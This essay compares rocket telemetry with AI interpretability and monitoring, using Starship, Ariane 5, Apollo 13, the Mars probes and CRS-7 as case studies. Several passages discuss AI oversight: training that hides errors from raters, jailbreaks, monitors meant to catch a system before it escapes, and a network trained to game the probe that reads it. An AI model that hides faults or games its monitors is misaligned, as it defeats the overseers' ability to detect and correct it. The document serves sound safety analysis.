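# Rocket telemetry as an analogy for interpretability and monitoring of AI systems

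## The argument that failures teach only when engineers can see inside

Rocket telemetry consists of measurements that sensors inside a rocket send to the ground during flight. If the rocket explodes, engineers still have a record of its pressures, temperatures and vibrations. Engineers improved rockets partly because instruments helped them find out why flights had failed. In discussions of AI safety, telemetry is an analogy for interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI systems, and monitoring, which observes what those systems write and do. The analogy supports the argument that AI developers will learn less from their systems' failures if they have no comparable instruments.

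### The Starship exchange of 2023

The argument grew out of an older dispute about whether AI developers can risk failing at all, and one launch brought that dispute to a wide audience. On 20 April 2023 Starship, a new SpaceX rocket, exploded over the Gulf of Mexico three minutes into its first flight. SpaceX called the launch a success, and the space policy scholar Wendy Whitman Cobb (2023) defended that description in *Why the explosion of Elon Musk's SpaceX rocket was a 'very successful failure'*. Michigan Public (2023) reported that SpaceX employees cheered as they watched the fireball, and the company wrote afterwards that in such a test "success comes from what we learn". The Federal Aviation Administration grounded Starship pending an investigation.

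Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods, drew a different lesson. He wrote on Twitter that someone whose most powerful rocket does not reach orbit and land safely on its first flight may be great at running a rocket company but is not qualified to run a company building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He added that no other human is qualified either and that the work should stop.

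Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, generally liked the rocket analogy but thought it failed here. Elon Musk's plans for Starship never depended on a perfect first flight, and a rocket company can tolerate a failure because it can learn from it. The investor Paul Graham objected that the two cases involve totally different risk trade-offs.

Yudkowsky answered that this difference was what he had meant. Rocket builders, he said, can blow up a few vehicles, learn what they could not have known beforehand and try again, whereas a failed superintelligence would leave nobody alive to make a second attempt. He added that a species able to build a superintelligence safely on its first attempt would also succeed on its first attempt at far easier things, such as Starship.

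That second claim is hard to support from a single explosion. SpaceX preferred a cheap failure to a long delay, so the explosion is little evidence of what its engineers could have done with more time and money. We also can't infer from it how much more a flawless first flight would have cost. If it would have added a tenth to the cost of the programme, getting things right the first time is mostly a matter of budget, and AI companies could pay a similar premium. If it would have multiplied the cost by ten, paying the premium becomes a hard political problem. The debate also tended to conflate having no second attempt after a fatal failure with having no chance to experiment beforehand. Yudkowsky's position implies only the first, since developers can still experiment on weaker systems.

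Ladish, Graham and Yudkowsky all assumed that builders learn something from an exploded rocket, but they disagreed about whether AI developers will be in a position to learn from failure. The telemetry argument concerns the more basic question of what conditions allow anyone to learn from a failure.

### Four premises

No single text appears to state the whole argument. Several writers hold parts of it, and put together the parts run as follows:

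1. Iterative engineering improves designs through failures whose causes engineers find.
2. Finding those causes requires internal readings of known meaning.
3. AI systems do not supply such readings.
4. Lessons from survivable failures must carry over to systems whose failure nobody would survive.

The conclusion is that trial and error will work worse for AI than it has for rockets. A "reading" here means a recorded number together with a justified statement of what the number measures.

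The nearest thing to a full statement is Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, contrasts the precise engineering of space missions with the "alchemy" by which AI companies try to give their systems particular goals. He adds that a space agency can buy another attempt for a few years' work and hundreds of millions of dollars. His contrast touches on premises 3 and 4, but he does not discuss instruments. (Another comparison between rocketry and interpretability concerns the dual use of research, the worry that work on understanding AI will help companies build more powerful AI, as some space technology helped the military.)

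John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, clearly states premise 1 in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, he writes, people try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. He thinks humanity probably survives if AI developers can do the same, so he wants researchers to focus on how this process might fail.

One of those ways is the concealment of problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, the program fails silently, and the customers are no better off. He sees the same danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Training removes the mistakes that raters notice but leaves the ones they overlook, which become harder to find because the obvious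 warnings have gone. Wentworth reasons from incentives and does not measure how often this happens.

His other examples concern problems that nobody thought to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades of large-scale use to appear, so a laboratory test would not have exposed it. Better sensors in the engine would not have exposed it either, because the harm was to people. Internal readings therefore don't guarantee that engineers will notice a problem, even where premise 2 is true and they need such readings to explain one.

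Premise 2 is stronger than anything Wentworth claims. He asks only that engineers be able to see the problem, not that they have calibrated measurements from inside the machine. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, comes a little closer to the premise. It lists communication devices "so we knew what our rockets were doing" among the things a voyage to the Moon required besides a theory of orbits, along with fuels and heat-resistant materials, but it doesn't develop the point.

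The same post contains support for an objection, which is that engineers can improve a design by discarding what fails, without finding out why it fails. Early rocket chemists worked partly from theory and partly by mixing things to see what happened. Tetranitromethane, one of the oxidisers they tried, tended to explode and blow off people's fingers. Monopropellants, which hold fuel and oxidiser in a single molecule, also blew up unpredictably when they were energetic enough to be useful, and chemists mostly abandoned them. A chemist can reject a substance that keeps exploding without a detailed record of how each explosion began.

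"Requires" is therefore too strong as a general rule. A weaker claim is that internal readings make the search for causes faster and more reliable, especially in a complicated machine that nobody wants to discard. This claim is enough for the argument, which concludes only that trial and error works less well for AI than for rockets. It could still work for AI to some degree.

A "jailbreak" is an input that tricks an AI model into doing what its developers tried to prevent. The number of possible jailbreaks is enormous, and according to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, developers can find them only by experiment. He suggests that looking inside models might allow a more systematic approach. His example concerns discovering failures more than explaining them, but developers who see only outcomes are limited in a similar way, because each successful attack reveals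 one weakness and little about where the others are.

### What developers can record

AI systems leave a great deal of data behind, and Premise 3 does not deny this. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through a very long series of simple calculations. Anyone with access to the computer running the model can see the simulated neurons, the connections between them and which neurons activate when the model answers a question, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a plain-language introduction to interpretability.

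Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a neural network computes. They stay the same from one question to the next, just as a piano's tuning stays the same from one piece to the next.

Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. They differ for each input, much as a piano's strings vibrate differently for each piece.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a network's activations. Researchers might collect activations while a model processes a thousand true and a thousand false sentences, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. Similarly, a mechanic who has heard many faulty cars learns which noise goes with a worn belt.

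Chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. It resembles the working a pupil writes beside a sum. A teacher can often spot the mistake there, but the pupil may have guessed the answer and filled in the working afterwards.

A log is a time-stamped record of what an AI system received, sent or did, such as messages, commands and network requests. It is like a bank statement, which shows when and to whom a customer made each payment, but not why.

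Yudkowsky and Soares defend premise 3 in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They begin with a claim by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that recent advances had solved the problem of opaque AI reasoning. The firm made this claim in a 2023 briefing to the US President and later in a statement to the UK Parliament. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told the US Senate the same thing, later conceded under questioning that it was untrue. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

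Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. They contrast this with IBM's chess program Deep Blue, whose builders could explain every number inside it. Their guess spans a factor of a hundred and isn't based on a calculation. Nanda's and Gao's statements are better evidence, since both work on the problem and neither had an obvious reason to belittle their own field. But those statements date from 2023 and 2024 and concern understanding in general. Researchers could have a trustworthy instrument for one property of a model while still being far from a general understanding of it.

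The interpretability company Goodfire is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but it describes the difficulty in nearly the same way. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and activations, so everything happening inside would be observable "if we just knew how to look". Goodfire differs from Yudkowsky and Soares in how quickly it expects researchers to learn. On either view, researchers can read the numbers but lack a justified statement of what they measure.

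### Survivable failures and the other kind

Premise 4 does not depend on the other three. Even a developer with excellent instruments would have to study failures in systems too weak to do irreparable harm, and then apply the lessons to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the gap between "before" and "after", in a passage that Adler quotes. Before the gap, an AI system cannot kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. After it, the system could do both, so every safeguard must already work. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, which is the central point of Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026).

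One reply is that good monitoring would let developers detect early that a system had gone wrong and switch it off before it escaped, making an otherwise fatal failure survivable. Adler answers that the detection scheme would then have to work on the first try that matters, though he is torn because he also feels that extra safeguards of this sort should add some robustness. His hesitation is reasonable. Getting a warning system right is a smaller task than getting an entire superintelligence right, but developers would have tested the warning system only on systems less capable than the one it is meant to catch.

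A reader can accept either premise 3 or premise 4 and reject the other. For example, someone who thinks interpretability will soon supply real readings may still doubt that those readings will be reliable for a superintelligence. A reader may also expect AI failures to stay survivable but worry that developers will repeat them because they can't diagnose them.

### From recording to repair

Engineers get from a failure to a better design in four steps. They record the numbers, interpret what they mean, diagnose the cause of the failure, and repair the design. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A complete recording is of little use to engineers who cannot interpret it, and they may correctly diagnose a fault that nobody knows how to fix.

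Yudkowsky and Soares describe with admiration a late 2024 demonstration by the research laboratory Transluce that got partway through all four. Language models of the time often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers asked Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, which number was bigger and recorded its activations as it gave the wrong answer. To interpret the activations, they used their earlier work, in which they had gathered statistics on which words and sentences most strongly activated each position in the network and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English.

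According to the summaries, some of the positions that activated most strongly, especially on the word "bigger", were associated with the attacks of 11 September 2001, dates in general or Bible verses. This suggested that the model was treating the numbers as dates or verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. This supports the diagnosis, because suppressing them should not have corrected the answer if the associations had been a coincidence.

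Yudkowsky applauded, and said he had never before seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly. He also noted that the same correction would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that knowing what millions of positions are associated with is not the same as knowing everything that one of them means. The case was also favourable because everybody knew the right answer beforehand and the error appeared on demand. The repair was narrow, because a model that permanently lost its activations for dates would presumably do worse on calendar questions.

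## How a rocket sensor reading gets its meaning

The Transluce researchers had to work out what a model's activations were associated with before they could use them. Rocket engineers seldom have to do this, because they decide what each number will stand for before launch. A telemetry reading gets its meaning from that preparation, most of which happens outside the sensor.

### From a pressure to a number on a screen

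To measure the pressure inside a rocket engine, an engineer installs a transducer, a device that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. In a common design, pressure bends a thin metal plate, and the bending changes the electrical resistance of a strip glued to it. This produces a small voltage, which an amplifier raises to a range such as 0 to 5 volts.

An analogue-to-digital converter then turns the voltage into a whole number, which engineers call a count. A 12-bit converter has 4,096 possible counts, so 0 volts becomes 0 and 5 volts becomes 4,095. If the sensor covers pressures from 0 to 350 bar and the count is 2,867, software on the ground can work backwards:

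voltage = 2,867 ÷ 4,095 × 5 ≈ 3.5 volts

pressure = 3.5 ÷ 5 × 350 ≈ 245 bar

Bars, degrees and the like are "engineering units", the form in which engineers want to see their data. The Range Commanders Council's *Telemetry Attributes Transfer Standard (TMATS) Handbook* (2022), a guide for people who exchange telemetry at US military test ranges, describes the same chain from physical phenomenon to voltage to bits to engineering units. According to the handbook, people have spent a surprising number of person-years arguing over which of these is the "measurement". "Raw" data is also ambiguous, since it can mean the voltage, the bits or even the converted figures.

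The count has to travel to the ground along with every other measurement. Under IRIG 106, the ranges' telemetry standard, a vehicle can send its data as a grid that repeats over and over. The handbook's example has two tyre pressures and two temperatures:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Row counter | Tyre pressure 1 | Engine temperature | Tyre pressure 2 |
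| Row 2 | Row counter | Tyre pressure 1 | Cabin temperature | Tyre pressure 2 |

Each cell, or "word", holds 16 bits. The transmitter sends the rows one after another at 25 complete grids a second, so each tyre pressure arrives 50 times a second and each temperature 25 times.

The receiver gets only a stream of bits, and it often starts listening in the middle or temporarily loses the signal, for instance when a fighter jet rolls and blocks the path to the ground. Each row therefore begins with a fixed 32-bit pattern. The receiver searches for this pattern and checks that it recurs after the right number of bits. After about three successes, it treats its position in the stream as known. It still needs the row counter, because word 3 holds the engine temperature in one row and the cabin temperature in the other, and in this example a single bit distinguishes the two rows.

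### The file that describes the bits

A separate file, not the stream itself, identifies word 3 as a temperature. The organisation that fitted the instruments gives this file to the test range. For each measurement, the file lists a name, a position in the grid, the order of the bits and a formula for converting them into engineering units. The Range Commanders Council's *Telemetry Standards* (2024) covers the bit stream in one chapter and the file in another.

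Real layouts can be much harder to guess than the tyre example. One in the Range Commanders Council's *Telemetry Standards* (2015) has a grid of 64 rows and a 16-bit measurement that appears in two of them. Ten of its bits are in word 113 and the other six are in word 121. An engineer with a perfect recording but not the file would have little reason to join those two fragments.

The file also determines what the count of 2,867 means. In binary it is 101100110011, and the same twelve bits give very different results under different descriptions:

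| Description in the file | Result |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor covering 0–350 bar | 245 bar |
| Temperature sensor covering 0–500 °C | 350 °C |
| The pressure sensor, with the bits in reverse order | 280 bar |
| The pressure sensor, with a leading 1 marking a negative number | −105 bar |

An engineer would reject a reading of −105 bar at once, because a gas cannot have a pressure below zero. But 280 bar is as believable as 245 bar, and 350 °C is plausible for something near an engine. A reading's meaning depends on how its bits are mapped to physical quantities, and a wrong mapping can still produce a plausible number.

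In the handbook's sample file, all four measurements have the same conversion formula, −5.12 + 0.0025 × count, so a count of 10,000 becomes 19.88 whether it came from a tyre or the engine. The file gives no units either, so a reader depends on the measurement's name to tell what 19.88 refers to. The committee presumably reused the formula to keep the example short, since real sensors would need their own.

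The handbook also demonstrates this by accident, because it prints its example in two file formats that give different locations for the second tyre's pressure. The older format puts it in word 4, but the newer one puts it in word 1, which holds the row counter. Software that followed the newer version would display the counter as a tyre pressure. If the rest of that word were empty, the display would stay within a few thousandths of −5.12 even if the tyre burst.

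### Four conditions for a known physical meaning

Correct decoding recovers the number that left the sensor. To say that the pressure in the engine really was 245 bar, an engineer needs more than that. "Known physical meaning" can be defined by four conditions:

1. The quantity has a definition that does not depend on the sensor. Pressure is force per unit area, whichever instrument measures it.
2. Someone has calibrated the sensor, which means comparing its output with an independent standard. A known weight pressing on a piston of known area is one such standard for pressure.
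3. A physical model states what the quantity does to the rest of the vehicle. If the pressure in the combustion chamber falls, for example, the thrust should fall too.
4. The sensor's output does not shape the thing it measures. Gas in the chamber pushes just as hard on the walls when the sensor is disconnected.

In the worked example, engineers can read 3.5 volts as 350 bar because the sensor was calibrated. Without calibration, 3.5 volts would show at most that the pressure was higher than at 3 volts. The physical model lets engineers check readings against each other and use them to diagnose problems. A pressure of 245 bar, for example, explains an explosion only if someone knows what that pressure does to the chamber.

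The last condition is too strict. Many rocket sensors feed a controller, which might open a valve when the pressure reading drops, so the sensor's output does affect the pressure. This doesn't undermine the reading as long as engineers know the path from sensor to valve and can allow for it, which they usually can because they built it. Problems arise when the thing measured adapts to the measurement in ways that nobody designed, as when Wentworth's imaginary software developers stopped reporting errors once their pay depended on the number on a dashboard.

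### Ariane 5 flight 501

A rocket's computer can misread a sensor in flight, with no time for anyone to correct it. This happened on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 on 4 June 1996. The inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the explosion to a single number that was too big for the memory set aside for it.

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The main computer steered by one and held the other in reserve. Both ran identical software, which was practically the same as Ariane 4's. Part of that software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It still ran for about 40 seconds of flight, because on Ariane 4 this had allowed a countdown to restart quickly after a late hold.

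Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, a value in the alignment software that depended on this speed became too large for the 16 bits available, and the reserve unit shut down. The active unit failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent the main computer a diagnostic bit pattern instead of flight data. The computer processed the pattern as the rocket's orientation and swivelled the nozzles hard to correct a deviation "that had not occurred". The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, began to break up and destroyed itself.

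Surprisingly many of the four conditions held in this accident. A rocket's orientation can be defined without reference to gyroscopes. Lions and his colleagues described the two units as still healthy when their software switched them off. The physical model was sound too, and it explains why a rocket at that angle broke up. The computer nevertheless steered by a number that had nothing to do with orientation. Correct decoding is also necessary, because the four conditions concern the relation between a sensor and a quantity and don't protect against decoding bits that did not come from the sensor's measurement.

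The accident also shows the difficulty with the fourth condition. The computer responded to a deviation that had not happened, and its response caused a real one. Someone who looked only at the rocket's final movements might have concluded that the unit had detected the start of a real problem. The investigators could tell cause from effect because they knew exactly how the unit's output reached the nozzles.

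Calibration had gone wrong less obviously. Alignment is a kind of calibration in which the software calculates the sensors' offsets by assuming that the rocket is standing still at a known place. Once the rocket is flying, the software treats its real movements as sensor errors. The procedure is valid on the launch pad but meaningless a few seconds later, even though the sensors have not changed.

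The failure was unusually easy to explain. Telemetry reached the ground until 42 seconds, and it quickly pointed to the inertial reference systems. But the design allowed only the first unit to fail to transmit the details of its fault. For the other unit, which had been steering the rocket, investigators read the memory of the wreckage after searching some 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. They then ran the software with the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the same sequence of failures. (Engineers have also had to investigate failures with far less data.)

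The inquiry's recommendations addressed what readings mean as well as the faulty line of code. It recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimate, that engineers identify every unstated assumption in the flight software about the values equipment can supply, and that failing components send more telemetry so that investigators depend less on recovering them. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) went further and treated the accident as a failure of system engineering. This fits the facts well, since the supplier was following the unit's specification when it made the processor stop after an error.

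### Apollo 13 and the question of whether to believe a reading

Flight controllers had the opposite problem in April 1970, when an oxygen tank failed on Apollo 13, a crewed mission to the Moon. Their instruments gave accurate readings that looked like instrument faults.

The crew had just switched on fans to stir the oxygen. According to NASA's Apollo Flight Journal, an annotated record of the mission, heat had damaged the insulation on the fans' wires while the tank was being emptied after a ground test. The astronauts heard a dull bang. NASA recounts that all telemetry from the spacecraft vanished for 1.8 seconds, and when it returned, controllers at several consoles began to report strange data, including a restart of the main computer.

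*Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions, reports that for the next few minutes the controllers had difficulty telling whether the readings were true or the sensors had somehow lost power. The doubt was reasonable because one of the two main electrical circuits had shown a low voltage, and a sensor without proper power can still produce a number. The failed tank's temperature now read off the top of its scale and its pressure off the bottom. A broken wire can also push a reading to the end of its scale, so the controllers could not tell from the numbers alone whether the readings were true.

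Calibration was of little help here because it had established how each sensor behaved when it was working, and the controllers needed to know whether the sensors still worked. They could use the physical model to find out, because a real leak and a power fault would affect the rest of the spacecraft differently. If oxygen was escaping, the fuel cells that used it to make electricity should fail, and two of the three did. The escaping gas should push the spacecraft like a small rocket engine, and the thrusters were firing far more than usual to hold the spacecraft steady. The gas should also be visible, and the crew could see it through a window.

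NASA's Apollo Flight Journal records that, about an hour and a half after the bang on Apollo 13, the astronaut Jack Swigert read out the pressure in the remaining oxygen tank as "just a hair over 200". Mission Control replied that its own figure agreed and that the temperature did too. If the gauge on board and the figure in Houston came from the same sensor, their agreement showed mainly that the radio link was working. The temperature was better evidence about the tank itself, because it was a separate measurement that physics ties to the pressure. The gas the crew saw outside the window was better still, because an electrical fault in the instruments could not have put it there.

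Ariane 5's second unit didn't help because both units ran the same software and failed for the same reason. The designers had planned for random breakdowns, which rarely affect two units at once. Extra instruments make a reading more trustworthy only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. On Apollo 13, the falling pressure, the dead fuel cells and the view from the window were fairly independent evidence of the problem.

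A physical model is useful only if somebody checks readings against it. The heaters in the failed oxygen tank had safety switches that should have opened when the tank grew too hot during the earlier ground operation, but the switches had welded shut. The heater current on a control panel would have shown this, but nobody compared it with what the switches were supposed to do.

### How thermometers came to measure something

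Temperature did not always satisfy the conditions for having a known meaning, though it and pressure now look like the safest examples. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how people came to trust thermometers before they had an independent standard to check them against.

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that he could not learn what the degrees on any thermometer "did mean". He wrote that each workman kept his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book). One remedy was to mark the scale at fixed points, such as the temperatures at which ice melts and water boils. This works only if the points really are fixed, and boiling was a problem because water can get hotter than its usual boiling temperature without boiling. It was also unclear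 how anyone could check that a point was fixed without a thermometer they already trusted.

Even perfect fixed points leave open what happens between them. Instrument makers divided the distance into equal steps, which assumes that the liquid in the tube expands evenly as it warms. Different liquids gave different answers. Thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees disagreed in between, as figures from Chang's book that NYU reproduces show:

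| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly, an experimenter would have to plot each liquid's expansion against the true temperature. But she can learn the true temperature only from a thermometer, and she needs the plot to choose a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. It arises whenever people infer a quantity they cannot observe directly from one they can, using a law they cannot test without already knowing the quantity they want to measure.

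When different kinds of thermometer disagree, one response is to say that each kind measures its own sort of temperature. Another is to choose one instrument by convention, perhaps the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. A realist cannot accept either response, because realists think that temperature is an objective property and that at most one of the conflicting readings can be right.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by testing whether thermometers were consistent, rather than trying to show that any of them was correct. He built several versions of each type, varied the details of their construction and checked whether they agreed with one another. This required no independent standard, since he compared instruments of a type only with each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that a physical magnitude can't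 have several incompatible values in the same situation just because the instruments differ. If two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass give different readings in the same bath of oil, then "the temperature according to mercury" is not a single number. Thermometers that used air did better than their rivals on this test.

Passing this test does not prove that an instrument is right, because instruments that agree may share an error and no one can test every variation in construction. Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough to rely on.

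Chang calls the larger process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they have some reason to trust, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. For temperature, they began with touch. Next came the thermoscope, which shows whether something has grown hotter or colder but has no numbers. People trusted it because it mostly agreed with touch. But lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold. The thermoscope gives a single reading for that water, so people came to trust it over their hands. Thermometers with numerical scales followed. In the middle of the nineteenth century, a century and a half after Halley's complaint, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, set out to define an absolute temperature that would not depend on any particular thermometer.

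A critic quoted on the links blog skybrian disputes this history, denying that there was ever a time when people could not say what thermometers measured. According to the critic, people said without hesitation that thermometers measured what they called temperature, even if their understanding would not satisfy a modern physicist. That may well be true, but Halley's complaint was about justification. A reading requires a justified statement of what the number measures, and people can use the word "temperature" confidently without having one.

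If Chang is right, the lack of an independent standard does not by itself disqualify a new instrument, such as a probe trained on a neural network's activations. Researchers can check whether differently built versions of the instrument agree, and whether it matches a cruder standard in cases where they already trust that standard. Early thermometer makers had an advantage, because the ice they used to mark their scales melted the same way however often anyone measured it, whereas training can reward a neural network for producing a particular probe reading.

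## What can be learned from a failure with and without internal readings

Ariane 5 and Apollo 13 sent readings to the ground as they failed. Two American spacecraft disappeared at Mars in the 1990s without sending any as they failed, so investigators had to work out what could have gone wrong and then argue about which possibility was most likely. Their progress tests the premise that engineers need internal readings to find a cause.

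### Two spacecraft that went silent

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. As planned, its signal stopped when it turned to enter the atmosphere and its antenna pointed away from Earth. Its operators never heard from it again. The project had to build the lander for about half the cost of the previous one, so it paid only for things that would directly help the craft land and left out telemetry during the descent.

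The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the Mars Polar Lander mission, appointed a review board that did not expect to find a probable cause of the loss. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board ended up with "little doubt" that the engines had shut down too early.

In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board's chairman, Casani (2000), explained how this could happen. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor for detecting the ground, and the software registered a landing if a sensor detected contact twice in a row. The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. Ground tests on an engineering model and on the next Mars lander showed that unfolding a leg could trigger its sensor, usually for long enough to register as a landing. The software should have ignored these early signals, but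 an error kept them in memory. At 40 metres, it would have started checking for contact, found the stored signal and cut the engines.

The lander was then falling at about 13 metres a second. Gravity on Mars accelerates a falling object by about 3.7 metres a second every second, so the speed at impact would have been

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres a second

The lander's designers had intended 2.4.

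All the evidence for this explanation came from the ground. The board considered 33 ways the mission could have failed and graded each by whether the design and testing looked robust and whether the relevant equipment had worked on the way to Mars. It judged seven plausible, including unsurvivable terrain and a parachute that came down on top of the lander. In *Testimony of Thomas Young*, Young reported from a separate review he had led that nobody could know whether the lander had got as far as firing its descent engines, but that if it had, an early shutdown was almost certain. An official quoted by the journalist William Harwood said that "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us". Investigators had found a fault that would have destroyed the lander, but they could not establish that it actually did.

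Two small probes called Deep Space 2 travelled on the same spacecraft and were also silent. The same board found four plausible causes, none of which stood out. One reason for the difference is that the probes' engineers had cancelled a full-speed impact test of a complete, powered probe, so there was much less evidence about how one would behave. Luck probably mattered too, because the lander happened to have one glaring mistake.

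NASA lost contact with Mars Observer on 21 August 1993, six years before the loss of the lander and three days before Mars Observer was due to enter orbit. Its operators had turned off the transmitter to protect it from shock while the spacecraft pressurised its fuel tanks. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes how the board began with about 60 scenarios and discarded those that were inconsistent with the lack of a signal.

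The board considered only failures that would have cut off contact at once. It then ruled out random breakdowns, because the failure must have happened in the 14 minutes when the transmitter was off (ten minutes) or warming up (four minutes). A breakdown that was equally likely at any moment of the eleven-month cruise had about a 1 in 35,000 chance of falling in that period. The board also required a single fault that could keep the spacecraft silent for hours or days and that had some connection with the pressurisation commands, several of which the spacecraft was carrying out for the first time.

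The most likely of the remaining scenarios was that oxidiser had seeped through some valves during the cruise, reacted with fuel in the pipework and burst the pipes. According to Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer*, escaping gas and fuel would then have made the spacecraft spin, and its automatic response to spinning would have interrupted the commands that turned the transmitter back on. The board described this conclusion as "supported (but not proven)" by laboratory tests of the leak and the reaction. It could not rule out a short circuit, a failed pressure regulator or an explosive charge that had shot out of its valve. A separate board, whose findings appear in JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*, also considered the loss of both computers or both transmitters.

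The Mars Observer board was therefore much less certain than the Mars Polar Lander board, although neither had telemetry from the critical minutes. Timothy Coffey, who led the Mars Observer board, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that it could not reach a conclusive finding with "no hard evidence to investigate".

Both boards wanted telemetry during critical events in future. JPL's board thought that leaving it out had been defensible for a project that had to land only one spacecraft, but not for a programme that planned to land more, because not knowing what had happened would hamper the later landers. Without telemetry, the board couldn't show that the radar, parachute logic, propellant heating, fuel pipes and much else had worked, which was partly why it recommended changing them, as well as the touchdown software, for the next lander.

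### Three thousand channels of data

Detailed telemetry can also leave the cause of a failure unsettled. On 28 June 2015, a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket broke up 139 seconds into CRS-7, a supply flight to the International Space Station. Investigators had more than 3,000 channels of telemetry as well as video and debris, according to SpaceX's *CRS-7 Investigation Update* (2015). But the telemetry ended only 0.893 seconds after the first sign of trouble, and engineers spent thousands of hours lining up the readings to the millisecond.

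SpaceX ran the main investigation under federal rules, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA releases summary of investigation into SpaceX’s 2015 launch failure* (2018), and concluded that a strut had snapped inside the upper stage's liquid oxygen tank. The manufacturer had certified the strut to withstand 10,000 pounds of force, but SpaceX believed it had failed at 2,000. The strut held a bottle of compressed helium, which was buoyant in the liquid oxygen. Once free, the bottle would have shot upwards, torn the helium pipes and hit the top of the tank.

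A NASA team analysed the same telemetry independently. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) counts 115 indications in the last fraction of a second of telemetry, nine of which the team could not fully explain. The team also considered other causes that might produce similar readings, including a leak of liquid oxygen into the space around a pipe that ran through the warmer fuel tank. Such a leak might have made the oxygen in the pipe boil and erupt. Computer models could not exclude this, so the team built a test rig. After two weeks of tests, the team concluded that too little heat would pass into the pipe to cause an eruption in under a second.

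The two investigations agreed about most of the accident but disagreed about how it started:

| | SpaceX | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| What destroyed the upper stage? | Too much pressure in the oxygen tank | Rupture of the oxygen tank |
| What caused that? | A strut broke and freed a helium bottle | The same, which NASA called "credible" |
| Why did the strut break? | Most probably a defect in the material | A defect, manufacturing damage, bad installation or other damage, all equally credible |

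NASA also found a design error. SpaceX had used an industrial-grade steel eye bolt at the end of the strut when it should have used an aerospace-grade one. It had not tested the part adequately and had disregarded the manufacturer's advice to allow a fourfold safety margin. A material defect would be largely the supplier's fault, but SpaceX was responsible for the design. NASA could examine the same readings as SpaceX, so it did not have to trust SpaceX's interpretation.

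No sensor reading seems to have shown whether the bolt was flawed or badly installed. Either fault would have released the bottle, and the pressures afterwards would presumably have been much the same.

NASA also criticised the telemetry system. SpaceX had begun sending data in packets whose timing was unpredictable, and NASA found that the resulting delay left "substantial portions of the anomaly data" in the upper stage's computer, so they never reached the ground. The finding associates this system with a later version of the Falcon 9 than the one that broke up, so it isn't clear how much data CRS-7 itself lost. A half-second delay hardly matters on an ordinary flight, but on CRS-7 it would have deprived investigators of more than half of the 0.893 seconds of data they most needed.

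SpaceX did not need to settle the disagreement before it flew again. It stopped using the struts, and in a statement that Good Morning America published, it noted that it had corrected or mitigated every credible cause. The next rocket of the same version flew successfully in January 2016. Replacing a suspect part protects against several explanations at once if they all involve that part. (One successful flight is little evidence that the repair worked, since the same version had flown successfully 13 times before CRS-7.)

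### How far a reading should change an opinion

Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability, shows how much an observation should change anyone's opinion about a cause. For two possible causes it can be written as

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one cause was responsible, divided by its probability if the other was.

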